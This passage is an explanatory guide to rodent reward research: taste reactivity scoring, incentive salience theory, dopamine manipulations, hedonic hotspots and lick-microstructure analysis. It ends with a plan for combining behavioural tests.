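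Some reactions come in long runs that would dominate a simple count. Berridge and Robinson therefore count each gape or sideways tongue protrusion once, but score rhythmic tongue protrusions in two-second blocks and paw licks in five-second blocks. Suppose a rat makes rhythmic tongue protrusions for seven seconds, licks its paws for six, sticks its tongue out sideways twice and gapes once. Its positive score is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and its aversive score is 1.

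The positive and aversive scores can change independently. A rat that has eaten until it refuses more food makes fewer positive reactions to a sweet taste, but it does not make aversive reactions more often.

Scorers have to judge what counts as a gape, so they should not know which animals had the treatment. Berridge and Robinson do not report whether their scorers knew this. Differences in how long animals are in view of the camera can also bias the results. Parker and Lopez found that pimozide, the dopamine blocker in Wise's experiments, increased aversive reactions to quinine, but the drugged rats moved around less and so spent more time in view. The increase disappeared when a later analysis corrected for this.

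### Do the reactions reflect palatability?

The same solution can produce different reactions depending on a rat's bodily state and experience, so the reactions are not a fixed reflex to a chemical. Hunger increases positive reactions to sugar, while pairing sugar with illness replaces them with gapes. Sodium deficiency makes rats react positively to concentrated salt solutions that they normally gape at. People's ratings of how pleasant these tastes are change in similar ways.

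Nader and colleagues objected that these treatments might change the sensation rather than the pleasure. After illness, sugar might remind the rat of something bitter. Berridge and Robinson reply that people who develop an aversion to a sweet food still find it sweet, but now dislike it. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, does not change how sweet sugar seems to people or stop rats from recognizing it, but opioid drugs do change how pleasant people find food and how rats react to it.

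Salt is a harder case, because a sodium shortage may change how strong it tastes. But a change in strength alone would not easily explain a switch from gapes to tongue protrusions. Recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, also suggest a change in pleasantness. Berridge and colleagues report that neurons there normally fired more to sugar than to very salty water. When the rats were short of sodium, the neurons fired as much to the salt as to the sugar.

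The reactions are also separate from the decision to eat or drink. Healthy rats drink more salt solution when they are short of sodium. In one experiment, rats with damage to the central amygdala did not, but their reactions to the solution in their mouths still became more positive, as they normally do.

### What incentive salience theory claims

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Kent Berridge recalls believing until the late 1980s that wanting and liking a reward always went together. Taste reactivity experiments on dopamine changed that view and led to incentive salience theory, which Berridge developed with Terry Robinson.

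The theory divides reward into "liking", learning and "wanting". An animal enjoys a reward, learns what predicts it, and then finds the reward and its cues attractive. This attraction is called incentive salience, and it is the part of reward that the theory assigns to dopamine. The quotation marks mean that neither "liking" nor "wanting" has to be conscious. "Wanting" also differs from having an explicit goal, because a person with an addiction may feel drawn to a drug while sincerely intending to avoid it.

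According to the theory, raising dopamine should make an animal seek a reward more but not enjoy it more. In Wyvell and Berridge's experiment, amphetamine strengthened the effect of a sugar cue but did not increase positive reactions to sugar.

Rats on pimozide at first pressed normally for food, which seems to conflict with the theory. If dopamine supplies the attraction, blocking it should have reduced pressing at once. Berridge and Robinson suggest that a low dose leaves an established attraction in place but prevents the food from renewing it, so the attraction fades with each reward. Pressing would then decline gradually, as it would if the food became less pleasant, so a separate measure of "liking" is needed to distinguish the two explanations.

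### Rats with almost no dopamine

Berridge's laboratory had previously found normal taste reactions in rats that had lost about 85% of the dopamine in the neostriatum. The remaining 15% might have been enough to produce normal reactions, so Berridge and Robinson repeated the experiment with more severe damage. They injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and analyzed the 12 that still refused all food 17 days later. They kept these rats alive by tube feeding.

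The 12 rats had lost an average of 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens. Eight had lost more than 98% in the neostriatum, and three of those had lost more than 99% in both regions.

| Test | Rats without dopamine | Control rats | Result in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong sucrose | 12 | 10 | More positive reactions to the stronger solution |
| A new sweet solution, before and after three pairings with illness | 8 | 7 | Fewer positive and more aversive reactions after the pairings |
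| Sucrose after diazepam, a tranquilizer that makes food more palatable | 7 | 5 | More positive reactions than without the drug |

The damaged rats also reacted to quinine much as controls did. The second and third tests matter because a rat could react normally to sugar through brainstem reflexes alone. Rats still make the basic reactions after surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem, but pairing a taste with illness no longer changes those reactions. This pairing did change the reactions of the dopamine-depleted rats, so the forebrain was still influencing them.

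A modest loss of pleasure could easily go undetected in groups this small. However, the eight rats with the greatest dopamine loss in the neostriatum made more positive reactions to sucrose than controls did, averaging 5.9 against 3.3. The evidence is weakest for the three rats that had lost nearly all dopamine in both regions. Diazepam roughly tripled their positive reactions, but with only three animals the increase was not statistically reliable. After the pairings with illness, all three made more aversive reactions, but one made as many positive reactions as before.

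The experiment is good evidence that rats can react normally to tastes with very little dopamine in these regions. Berridge and Robinson acknowledge that dopamine might still contribute to "liking" in a healthy brain, if other systems can take over when it is missing.

### Mice with extra dopamine

The opposite test raises dopamine. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003), Peciña and colleagues studied mice with 10% of the normal amount of the dopamine transporter, the protein that clears dopamine after neurons release it. These mice had about 70% more dopamine outside their neurons than normal mice.

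The experimenters trained the mice to run down a 75-centimeter alley for sweet breakfast cereal. The mutants learned faster and took a more direct route during training.

| Behavior during training | Mutant mice | Normal mice |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses per trial | 1.3 | 15.2 |
| Reversals per trial | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Speed while running toward the food | About the same | About the same |

The similar running speeds make a motor explanation unlikely. General restlessness is also unlikely, because it should have made the mutants explore the alley more, but they went straight to the food. They did explore more than normal mice in the taste test chamber.

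In the taste test, the mice drank sucrose at three concentrations, and the experimenters scored their reactions in the five seconds after each bout. All the mice reacted more positively to sweeter solutions. The mutants reacted like normal mice to the two weaker solutions and made slightly fewer positive reactions to the strongest. Extra dopamine therefore did not seem to make sugar more enjoyable.

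The evidence that it increased "wanting" in particular is less direct. The mutants might have reached the food sooner because they learned faster, and the two groups performed equally well by the end of training. The result also fits the argument in *Putting desire on a budget* that dopamine makes animals spend more energy without changing which foods they prefer. Because the mice had the mutation from birth, their brains could also have adapted to it in other ways.

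Three mutants had died when the experimenters withheld food for 22 hours a day, so they avoided surgery and let the mice drink for themselves. Scoring only the moments after drinking reduced the influence of how much each mouse drank. But the mice still had to want the sucrose enough to start drinking, so this taste test also lacked one of the method's main advantages.

### Places in the brain that increase "liking"

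The dopamine results are informative because other drugs do increase positive reactions. These include drugs that act on opioid receptors and drugs that act on the receptors for endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. They have this effect only in a few small brain areas, which Berridge and colleagues call hedonic hotspots.

One hotspot, in the shell of the rat's nucleus accumbens, measures about a cubic millimeter and takes up less than a tenth of the accumbens. Injecting it with DAMGO, which stimulates one type of opioid receptor, doubles or triples positive reactions to sucrose. Anandamide, an endocannabinoid, more than doubles them when injected into an overlapping area. Both drugs also make rats eat more.

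| Where DAMGO goes | Positive reactions to sucrose | Eating |
|---|---|---|
| Accumbens hotspot | Two to three times as many | More |
| Most of the rest of the accumbens | No increase | More |
| A small area farther back in the accumbens shell | Fewer | More |
| Back half of the ventral pallidum | Twice as many | More |
| Front of the ventral pallidum | Fewer | Less |

The same drug can therefore make a rat eat more whether it increases, decreases or does not change the rat's enjoyment of sugar. Measuring only food intake would miss this difference. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus also makes rats eat eagerly, but their reactions to food become, if anything, more aversive.

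The hotspots seem to work together. Blocking opioid receptors in either one can prevent stimulation of the other from increasing positive reactions. But when experimenters blocked these receptors in the pallidum hotspot, stimulating the one in the accumbens still made rats eat more.

### A cue for disgusting salt becomes attractive

The theory also holds that a cue's attraction depends on the animal's bodily state when it meets the cue, not only on its past experience with the cue. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with a cue that rats had always had reason to avoid.

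Whenever one lever slid into the chamber with a sound, the rats received a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A different lever and sound came before sucrose, and a third lever predicted nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats approached and nibbled the sucrose lever but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters gave the rats a hormone and a diuretic that create a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change, so the treatment had not simply made the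 rats more active or more interested in levers in general.

A model that stores one learned value for each cue cannot explain this. Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of −10, and each taste of salt corrects a tenth of the model's error. If the taste is now worth +10, the first taste raises the stored value to −10 + 0.1 × (10 + 10) = −8. The lever would still repel the rats after one pleasant taste of salt, and these rats had not yet had one.

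The result also differs from the incentive learning experiments, in which rats that were no longer thirsty kept pressing for a drink unless they had already tasted it when not thirsty. A cue's effect may adjust to the body's needs more directly than a goal's value does. Berridge and Robinson describe a related experiment by Dickinson and Dawson, who trained hungry rats and then tested them when they were thirsty. A cue for sugar solution made the rats work harder, but a cue for dry pellets did not.

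However, the salt experiment separates "wanting" and "liking" only from past experience, while the dopamine experiments separate them from each other. More than 80% of the rats also made positive facial reactions to the salt lever before they had tasted salt in the new state. When they did taste it, they made about 40 times as many positive reactions as before. The cue and salt appetite together activated the nucleus accumbens and the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons, but the experiment did not test the effect of blocking dopamine, so it does not establish that dopamine caused the change.

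Salt may also be a special case. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments in which rats short of sodium sought out a bitter or sour taste that had previously been mixed with salt. Sodium is a basic need, so other rewards might not show such a sudden reversal.

### When a movement problem looks like less pleasure

Positive reactions such as sticking out the tongue are movements, so a drug that impairs movement could reduce them even if sucrose tastes as good as ever. Researchers usually check for this by also testing an unpleasant taste. In an invented example, Drug R makes sucrose less pleasant, and Drug S makes all mouth and paw movements less frequent.

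| | Positive reactions to sucrose | Aversive reactions to sucrose | Aversive reactions to quinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Drug R | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Drug S | 6 | 1 | 5 |

A drug that dulled the sense of taste could resemble Drug S. The experimenter can check for this by using stronger solutions, which should bring the reactions back toward normal if the problem is taste.

This reasoning helped resolve a dispute about pimozide. Treit and Berridge had found that haloperidol did not change reactions to a one-minute infusion of sucrose or quinine. Parker's laboratory then infused sucrose for ten minutes and found that pimozide reduced positive reactions, especially in the later minutes and on later days, which looked like a gradual loss of pleasure.

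Researchers from both sides repeated the work together. Pimozide generally had no effect during the first minute of the infusion. Later, it gradually reduced both positive reactions to sucrose and aversive reactions to quinine. A loss of pleasure should not make quinine less unpleasant, so they concluded that the drug made it hard to keep up a vigorous response. The same problem might have gone unnoticed in the dopamine-depleted rats, whose infusions lasted only one minute.

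### Does a reaction mean that the rat feels pleasure?

In Berridge and Robinson's view, the reactions show how the brain evaluates a taste, and that evaluation usually leads to conscious pleasure but does not have to. They do not claim that the test measures felt pleasure. Rats with a disconnected forebrain still react to tastes, and so do babies born without most of the forebrain, who probably feel little or nothing.

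This definition answers one objection to the test but limits what the test can establish. If "liking" can occur without any feeling, a drug might take away the feeling and leave a rat's reactions intact. The test also works only for tastes and for cues that predict them. It cannot measure how much a rat "likes" cocaine, warmth or company, so applying the dopamine results to those rewards requires other evidence.

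### What people report

People can say how much they like something, although their answers have problems of their own. Berridge and Robinson review several drug studies.

| Study | Drug | Wanting or craving | Liking or euphoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brauer and de Wit, amphetamine | Pimozide | Lower at the highest dose | No change |
| Ohuoha and colleagues, cocaine | Haloperidol or fluphenazine (both dopamine blockers) | Not reported in the review | No change |
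| Berger and colleagues, videos of crack cocaine | Haloperidol | Lower | Lower, but by less |
| Haney and colleagues, cocaine | Pergolide (stimulates dopamine receptors) | Higher | Lower |

They also cite a survey of ten studies in which dopamine blockers reduced the euphoria from amphetamine in only two, typically at doses high enough to cause unpleasant symptoms. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine neurons, rated sweet and salty tastes as no less pleasant than other people did. A 2015 review, *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, concludes that changing dopamine does not reliably change "liking" in animals or people.

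The haloperidol study with videos is a partial exception. The trial by Wall and colleagues, in which dopamine blockade reduced pleasure, is a clearer one. Most of the older studies used a shorter blockade and tested the pleasure of stimulant drugs, and either may explain why their results differed.

Berridge and Robinson suggest that people can confuse wanting with liking when they describe their feelings. For instance, a drug that made the world seem more attractive might lead someone to report pleasure. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test with self-reports. If unchanged ratings of pleasure count in favor of the theory, lower ratings should count against it unless there is independent evidence of confusion.

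### Why voluntary drinking can give a different answer

Taste reactivity tests require surgery and slow scoring, so researchers have looked for signs of "liking" in ordinary drinking. In the sucrose preference test, an animal can drink either sugar solution or water. *Dissociation of wanting and liking in the sucrose preference test* proposes that the preference for sugar over water reflects "liking" and the total amount of sugar consumed reflects "wanting". But both measures depend on what the animal chooses to drink, so a change in attraction could affect either one.

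The same problem underlies a disagreement about dopamine. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that raclopride, a dopamine blocker, shortens rats' bursts of licking much as diluting the sucrose does, which suggests the drug makes sucrose less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* replies that a rat has to approach the spout and keep drinking, so the drug could change licking by reducing "wanting" alone.

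## Read palatability, fullness and motor change from licking

The timing of a rat's licks at a drinking spout can help separate taste from fullness, motivation and movement. A sensor called a lickometer records each lick.

### Dividing up a lick record

Rats lick about six or seven times a second, and mice about eight to ten. *Analysis of the microstructure of the rhythmic tongue movements of rats* (Davis and Smith, 1992) sorted the intervals between licks into three ranges. More than 90% of intervals last less than 250 milliseconds, according to *Investigating the effect of physiological need states on palatability and motivation* (Naneix, Peters and McCutcheon). A network of neurons in the hindbrain probably sets this rhythm. An interval of 250 to 500 milliseconds may mean that the tongue missed the spout or that the rat made some other mouth movement. During longer intervals, the rat has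 usually stopped drinking to do something else, such as walk or groom.

A burst is a run of licks that ends with one of these longer pauses. Davis and Smith called it a cluster, and others call it a bout. In a hypothetical record, a rat makes six runs of licks, with 0.15 seconds between licks in each run.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licks | 12 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
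| Pause afterward (seconds) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6 | 0.4 | 12 | End |

If a pause must exceed 0.5 seconds to end a burst, runs 1 and 2 form one burst of 20 licks, and runs 4 and 5 form another. Runs 3 and 6 are bursts of 10 licks each.

| Measure | Value in this record | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lick rate within runs | 6.7 per second | Motor rhythm of the tongue |
| Average burst size | 15 licks | Palatability |
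| Number of bursts | 4 | Willingness to return to the spout, which fullness reduces |
| Initial lick rate | 30 licks in the first 10 seconds | Taste, before the gut has much influence |
| Decline in lick rate | 30, 20, then 10 licks per 10 seconds | Feedback from the gut |

This record is too short for the gut to have much effect. In a real session, an experimenter might measure the initial lick rate over the first minute and the decline over the next half hour. The last two interpretations come from Davis's account of how a meal ends, which Smith (2001) reviews in *John Davis and the meanings of licking*. In that account, taste encourages the rat to keep drinking, while signals from the stomach and small intestine increasingly discourage it.

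### Sweeter solutions and sham feeding

When Davis and Smith gave rats seven concentrations of sucrose, burst size rose steadily with concentration, but the number of bursts peaked at middle concentrations. Total intake usually peaks there too. A rat given a very sweet solution drinks in long bursts but returns to the spout less often, probably because the sugar fills it up.

Mice show a similar pattern. Austen, Strickland and Sanderson (2016), in *Memory-dependent effects on palatability in mice*, gave 16 mice four concentrations of sucrose, each in a 30-minute session. Licking bursts grew larger from 2.5% to 20% sucrose, while intake rose up to 10% and then fell. Someone who measured only intake might have concluded that the mice liked 20% sucrose less than 10%.

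Sham feeding tests the influence of the gut more directly. The rat tastes and swallows normally, but a surgical opening lets the solution drain out before it fills the gut. Davis and Smith found that rats sham feeding on maltose, another sugar, drank for longer and started more bursts, but the bursts were no larger. This is good evidence that feedback from the gut mainly affects how often a rat returns to the spout.

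The decline in lick rate is harder to interpret. Davis, Smith and Kung (1994), in *Abdominal vagotomy alters the structure of the ingestive behavior of rats*, found that cutting the vagus nerve made rats' meals of milk and sucrose smaller, because their licking slowed down faster. Losing the signals this nerve carries from the gut to the brain might be expected to lengthen meals instead, but the nerve also carries signals to the stomach, so cutting it may change how the stomach handles food. There may also be little decline to measure outside a short test session. Rushing and colleagues (1997), in *High lick rate is maintained throughout spontaneous liquid meals*, found that lick rate stayed high throughout each meal in 16 rats that lived on milk and could drink whenever they liked.

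The number of bursts can also change without any change in the gut. In *Contributions of Pavlovian incentive motivation to cue-potentiated feeding*, a cue for sucrose made rats start drinking more often but did not lengthen their bouts. A drop in the number of bursts could therefore mean that an animal is fuller or less motivated to drink.

### Bitter water and the taste nerves

If burst size reflects taste, making a solution bitter should shrink the bursts, and cutting the taste nerves should prevent this. Spector and St. John (1998) tested both predictions in *Role of taste in the microstructure of quinine ingestion by rats*. They cut one or both of the main nerves from the tongue's taste buds in some rats and performed sham surgery on others. The thirsty rats drank water in one 45-minute session and a quinine solution in a later one.

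| Nerve cut | Rats | Change in licking with quinine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Smaller bursts, less fluid per lick, more bursts, shorter pauses |
| Chorda tympani | 7 | Same as in rats with intact nerves |
| Glossopharyngeal | 8 | Intermediate |
| Both | 6 | Much weaker |

Rats with intact nerves drank much less quinine than water, but they returned to the spout more often. They kept returning because they were thirsty, but the bitter taste shortened their bursts of licking. Judged by intake alone, they could have seemed less motivated to drink.

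The groups with cut nerves were small, but the result is hard to explain without taste, because all the rats were thirsty and drank the same quinine. Spector and St. John conclude that taste mainly affects when a burst of licking ends, while the animal's bodily state has more influence on when one starts.

Learning that a taste leads to illness has similar effects. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* reports that pairing sucrose with lithium chloride reduces the initial lick rate and burst size but increases the number of bursts. These changes agree with results from taste reactivity tests, although Naneix and colleagues note that few studies have used the two methods side by side.

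### Equal intakes with different patterns

Two treatments can reduce drinking by the same amount in different ways. Moran and Schwartz (1995), in *Microstructural analysis of synergistic interactions in the control of meal size*, used a drug that mimics cholecystokinin, a gut hormone that reduces eating. A high dose reduced 30-minute intake as much as a low dose combined with saline in the stomach, but the two treatments produced different patterns of licking.

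Past experience can change burst size without changing intake. Austen and colleagues gave eight mice 32% sucrose and another eight 4% sucrose every day for eight days. When both groups then received 4% sucrose, they drank about the same amount, but the mice switched from 32% licked in smaller bursts for the first two minutes.

In another of their experiments, 16 mice licked sucrose in larger bursts when its flavor was familiar than when it was new, though intake again did not differ. These differences lasted only the first few minutes of the test, so whole-session averages could have hidden them. Treated and untreated animals also need the same prior experience with a solution, or a difference in burst size might come from their expectations.

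### Check the rhythm of the tongue

A drug that weakens the tongue can lengthen each lick and the interval before the next one. Researchers can therefore use the lick rate within bursts to check for motor impairment, much as they use the minimum press time in the progressive-ratio model.

*The 5-HT2C receptor agonist, lorcaserin, and the 5-HT6 receptor antagonist, SB-742457* reports how lorcaserin, an appetite suppressant, changed rats' licking for glucose. At 1 mg/kg, the rats licked less and started fewer bouts. The length of the bouts and the lick rate within them did not reliably change, so impaired tongue movement is an unlikely explanation. At 3 mg/kg, the rats also licked more slowly within each bout, so a motor effect could have contributed to the drop in intake.

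The same check can help show that a change is due to taste. In *The Palatability of Lopinavir and Ritonavir*, researchers dissolved tablets of two HIV drugs in milk. Rats licked this mixture less in the first minute than plain milk, but the usual interval between licks within a burst stayed at 150 to 170 milliseconds. Intervals between 250 milliseconds and one second became more common, which is typical when rats gape or stick out their tongues sideways between licks. A missed lick can leave a gap of similar length, so an experimenter may need video to tell disgust from poor aim.

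A rat could lick at a normal rhythm but have trouble walking to the spout, so a normal rhythm does not rule out every motor problem. A small change in rhythm does not prove a motor problem, since food deprivation slowed the initial rhythm from 6.9 to 6.6 licks per second in an experiment that Naneix and colleagues review.

*Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reviews experiments in which two drugs that block different dopamine receptors reduced bursts of drinking at different points in a session. SCH 23390, which blocks D1-like receptors, made rats start fewer bursts of sucrose drinking from the beginning of the session. High doses of raclopride, which blocks D2-like receptors, reduced the number of bursts only after a few minutes of drinking.

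The late drop on raclopride may not reflect fullness, because rats used to 10% sucrose showed the same pattern when they first received 2% sucrose, which should fill them less. Their bursts were not reliably smaller on that first day, so the number of bursts changed in response to the weaker reward before burst size did. This complicates the usual division between the two measures. Almost all the detailed evidence on when bursts occur within a session comes from one laboratory.

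### Which pauses should end a burst?

Changing the pause criterion can alter both the number and the size of bursts found in the same licks. The table shows the invented record scored with four criteria.

| Pause that ends a burst | Number of bursts | Average burst size |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.25 seconds | 6 | 10 licks |
| More than 0.5 seconds | 4 | 15 licks |
| More than 1 second | 3 | 20 licks |
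| More than 10 seconds | 2 | 30 licks |

Davis and Smith chose a pause of 0.5 seconds to mark the end of a licking burst in rats. In 1998, Spector and colleagues compared criteria from 0.3 to 100 seconds and preferred 1 second, because a rat might miss the spout several times in a row without meaning to stop. At 0.15 seconds per lick, three misses leave a gap of 0.6 seconds, which would end a burst under the 0.5-second rule but not the 1-second rule. Other researchers have used longer criteria, such as 3 seconds in *Stress and Sucrose Intake Modulate Neuronal Activity in the Anterior Hypothalamic Area*.

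The choice of pause criterion sometimes makes little difference. Austen and colleagues analyzed their sucrose data with three criteria, and burst size rose with concentration under all of them. Concentration accounted for 57% of the relevant variation in burst size with a criterion of 0.25 seconds, 72% with 0.5 seconds and 74% with 1 second.

Johnson, Sherwood and colleagues (2010), in *An analysis of licking microstructure in three strains of mice*, found that the criterion mattered more. Sucrose concentration affected burst size only with a 1-second criterion, which was also the best for detecting differences between strains. The disagreement may come from the equipment, since their mice lapped from a small well that a pump refilled from time to time, while Austen's licked from a pipette. Because the strains differed, researchers testing a genetic change should compare mice from the same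 background strain.

A flexible criterion can make a result look stronger than it is. *Licking microstructure behavior classifies a spectrum of emotional states in mice* used 0.3 seconds partly because it best separated the conditions being compared. Choosing the criterion before looking at the results, or reporting results for several criteria, would avoid this problem.

### Hunger can change burst size

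If burst size depended only on the solution, hunger would not affect it. Experiments that Naneix and colleagues review give conflicting results.

| Hungry animals compared with fed ones | Pause criterion | Burst size | Number of bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, weak sucrose (Davis and Perez) | 0.5 seconds | Same | More |
| Rats, strong sucrose (Davis and Perez) | 0.5 seconds | Larger | Fewer |
| Rats, range of sucrose concentrations (Spector and colleagues) | 1 to 10 seconds | Same | More |
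| Rats, 5% sucrose (Verharen and colleagues) | 1 minute | No reliable change | No increase |
| Mice, sucrose (two studies) | 1 second | Larger | More |

In the data from Spector and colleagues, hunger made bursts smaller with a criterion of 0.3 seconds and larger with one of 30 seconds or more.

Larger bursts in a hungry animal could reflect a real change in palatability, since hunger also increases positive taste reactions to sugar. A drug could therefore shrink bursts by reducing hunger, without acting on taste directly. Past hunger may also affect burst size. In one reviewed experiment, rats that were no longer hungry took larger bursts if they had previously drunk sucrose while hungry, which resembles incentive learning.

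Other needs can change licking for specific solutions. Rats short of sodium take more and larger bursts of salt solution, in line with their taste reactions. Naneix and colleagues found that rats on a low-protein diet took larger bursts of a solution containing casein, a milk protein, than of one containing carbohydrate, but only when both were available. The bursts were similar when the rats had one solution at a time, so a single-bottle test would have missed the difference.

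Drinking also affects burst size. In *A biphasic reduction in a measure of palatability following sucrose consumption*, Strickland, Austen and Sanderson found that mice licked in smaller bursts soon after drinking sucrose. Burst size recovered within 10 minutes but had dropped again an hour after the first drink. The second drop is hard to attribute to a brief dulling of taste and may reflect fullness.

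### False contacts and analysis software

Many lickometers detect a lick when the tongue completes an electrical circuit with the spout. A drop of fluid can keep the circuit closed between licks, so the sensor records several licks as one long contact. Suppose the 8th through 12th licks in a burst of 20 merge this way, and the next recorded contact begins 0.75 seconds after the long one started. If the software measures pauses from the start of one contact to the start of the next and ends a burst at any pause longer than 0.5 seconds, it will record two bursts of eight licks each.

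lickcalc, an open web application for analyzing lick records, can detect these errors if the experimenter has recorded when each contact ends as well as when it begins. By default, it flags contacts longer than 0.3 seconds, and the user can exclude them. Excluding a long contact does not recover the licks hidden inside it, so its developers also recommend setting the spout back from the chamber wall.

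By default, the program uses a pause criterion of 0.5 seconds and counts a run of licks as a burst only if it contains at least three. Users can change both settings, apply them to many files at once and analyze the early and late parts of a session separately.

### A small effect for learned preferences

Burst size responds strongly to sugar concentration but may miss subtler changes in palatability. Riordan and Dwyer (2019), in *Licking microstructure and hedonic changes after flavour preference learning in rats*, trained 80 rats with two flavors, one mixed into a 16% carbohydrate solution and the other into a 2% solution. When both flavors were later available at the same carbohydrate concentration, the rats strongly preferred the one previously paired with the 16% solution.

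The rats also drank each flavor separately, mixed with 16% carbohydrate. Bursts were slightly larger for the preferred flavor overall, but the difference was statistically reliable in only one of the four groups. Riordan and Dwyer combined these results with similar earlier ones in a meta-analysis and found an average difference of 4.7 licks per burst (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 7.3).

To compare this with other experiments, they used Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

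| Comparison | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Burst size after drinking flavors mixed with carbohydrate | 0.16 |
| Other training or testing methods, including taste reactivity | 0.51 to 1.15 |
| Burst size for 16% compared with 2% carbohydrate | 1.85 |

An experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 600 animals per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16, but only about six per group for an effect of 1.85. Comparing each rat with itself, as Riordan and Dwyer did, requires fewer animals, but a typical drug experiment could still easily miss an effect as small as 0.16. Unchanged burst size is therefore weak evidence that a treatment left palatability intact.

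The small effect may be partly due to the training, not just the measure. The taste of carbohydrate in the drink may mask the flavor and weaken what the rat learns about it. In an earlier experiment, rats drank a flavor while nutrients went straight into the stomach, and the effect on burst size was 0.85. Riordan and Dwyer could not tell whether their training had produced a small change in palatability or their test had missed part of a larger one.

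### Early licking after gastric bypass

After gastric bypass surgery, rats gradually eat less sugar and fat. The surgery might have made these foods taste worse, or the rats might be responding to what happens after they swallow. *Reduced sweet and fatty fluid intake after Roux-en-Y gastric bypass in rats* (Mathes, Bohnenkamp and colleagues, 2015) compared 8 to 10 bypass rats with 12 that had sham surgery. The rats could drink sucrose for an hour a day for five days, then a fat emulsion, and finally a chocolate nutrition drink.

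| | Sucrose and fat emulsion | Chocolate drink |
|---|---|---|
| First meal | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups |
| Later intake | Lower in bypass rats | Rose in sham-operated rats, stayed stable in bypass rats |
| Licking early in each meal | Similar throughout | Lower in bypass rats, mainly because it rose in the others |

When the groups drank different amounts, the bypass rats usually licked in smaller bursts, which researchers normally interpret as a sign that rats find a drink less palatable. But with sucrose and fat, their licking at the start of each meal stayed normal even after their total intake had fallen. If they had come to dislike the taste, as rats do after it is paired with illness, they should have licked less from the start.

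Mathes and colleagues conclude that the bypass rats drank less only after some experience of the drinks' effects after swallowing. The rats may have learned from earlier meals to stop sooner, while still finding the first licks as attractive as before. The results for the chocolate drink are less clear, because early licking differed between the groups. Blonde, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet*, found a similar sequence when rats could choose among five palatable foods. After bypass surgery, the rats ate a large first meal and cut back only at later ones.

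## Combine the tests into one diagnosis

Small lick bursts can mean that a drink tastes worse or that the rat is less hungry, and a low breakpoint can mean weak motivation or weak forelegs. The tests are ambiguous in different ways, so an experimenter who runs several can often rule out explanations that a single test would leave open.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected result in a treated rat compared with an untreated one. Bold marks the results that best separate an explanation from its closest alternatives.

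| Explanation | Time per press | Breakpoint | Chow eaten when the lever is also available | Preference for the valued lever after devaluation | Effect of a food cue on pressing | Reactions to tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loss of motivation | Normal | Lower | **Less** | Kept | Weaker | Normal, or slightly less positive to sucrose |
| Loss of "liking" | Normal | Lower | Depends on which foods taste worse | Kept | Mostly normal | **Less positive to sucrose, normal to quinine** |
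| Motor slowing | **Longer** | Lower | Same or more | Kept | Normal as a ratio | Normal, or fewer of every kind |
| Shift to habit | Normal | Hard to predict | Hard to predict | **Lost** | Normal | Normal |
| Loss of cue-driven "wanting" | Normal | Normal or lower | Same or more | Kept | **Little or none** | Normal |
| Lost knowledge of what responses produce | Normal | Lower | Same or more | **Lost** | **General effect only** | Normal |

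A general loss of motivation here means that the rat wants all food less, as it would after a large meal. Untreated rats that have already eaten show what else changes when appetite falls. In *Ghrelin's effects on food motivation in rats*, rats that had eaten chow pellets freely overnight earned fewer of them on a progressive ratio and also moved around less during the session, so a similar drop in movement after a drug need not be a motor problem.

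Timing each part of the task is another way to check for a movement problem. *Locomotor- and Reward-Enhancing Effects of Cocaine Are Differentially Regulated by Chemogenetic Stimulation* describes mice that touched a screen to earn sweetened milk. When the experimenters inhibited dopamine neurons in the midbrain, the mice worked less and took longer to return to the screen after each reward, but they collected the milk as quickly as before. A movement problem should have slowed both trips. The mice also drank as much free milk as controls did and had an equally strong preference for it over water.

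If an animal presses less even when there is no food to taste, that counts against a loss of "liking". *Implication of dorsostriatal D3 receptors in motivational processes* reports that after D3 dopamine receptors in the dorsal striatum were blocked, rats could still start pressing for sucrose but gave up sooner. They also gave up sooner when pressing produced no sucrose, so a duller taste could not have been the cause.

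Habit and lost knowledge are the hardest pair to separate, because both abolish the preference for the valued lever. Adding an inactive lever helps, because a rat with a habit should press only the levers it was trained on, whereas a rat that no longer knows what the levers do, and has no habit, should press the inactive one too. Specific transfer is a second check, but Corbit and Balleine's rats with basolateral amygdala lesions showed that it isn't decisive.

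### Order, controls and timing

An extinction test, a learned aversion, weeks of lever practice, or tasting the food while on a drug can each change how an animal behaves in later tests. One workable plan is therefore to divide the animals into three groups and give all of them the motor checks.

| Group | Tests, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Transfer, then devaluation by satiety with a new lever and a new food |
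| 2 | Progressive ratio, then lever pressing with chow available, then both foods free |
| 3 | Surgery to fit a cheek tube, then taste reactivity |

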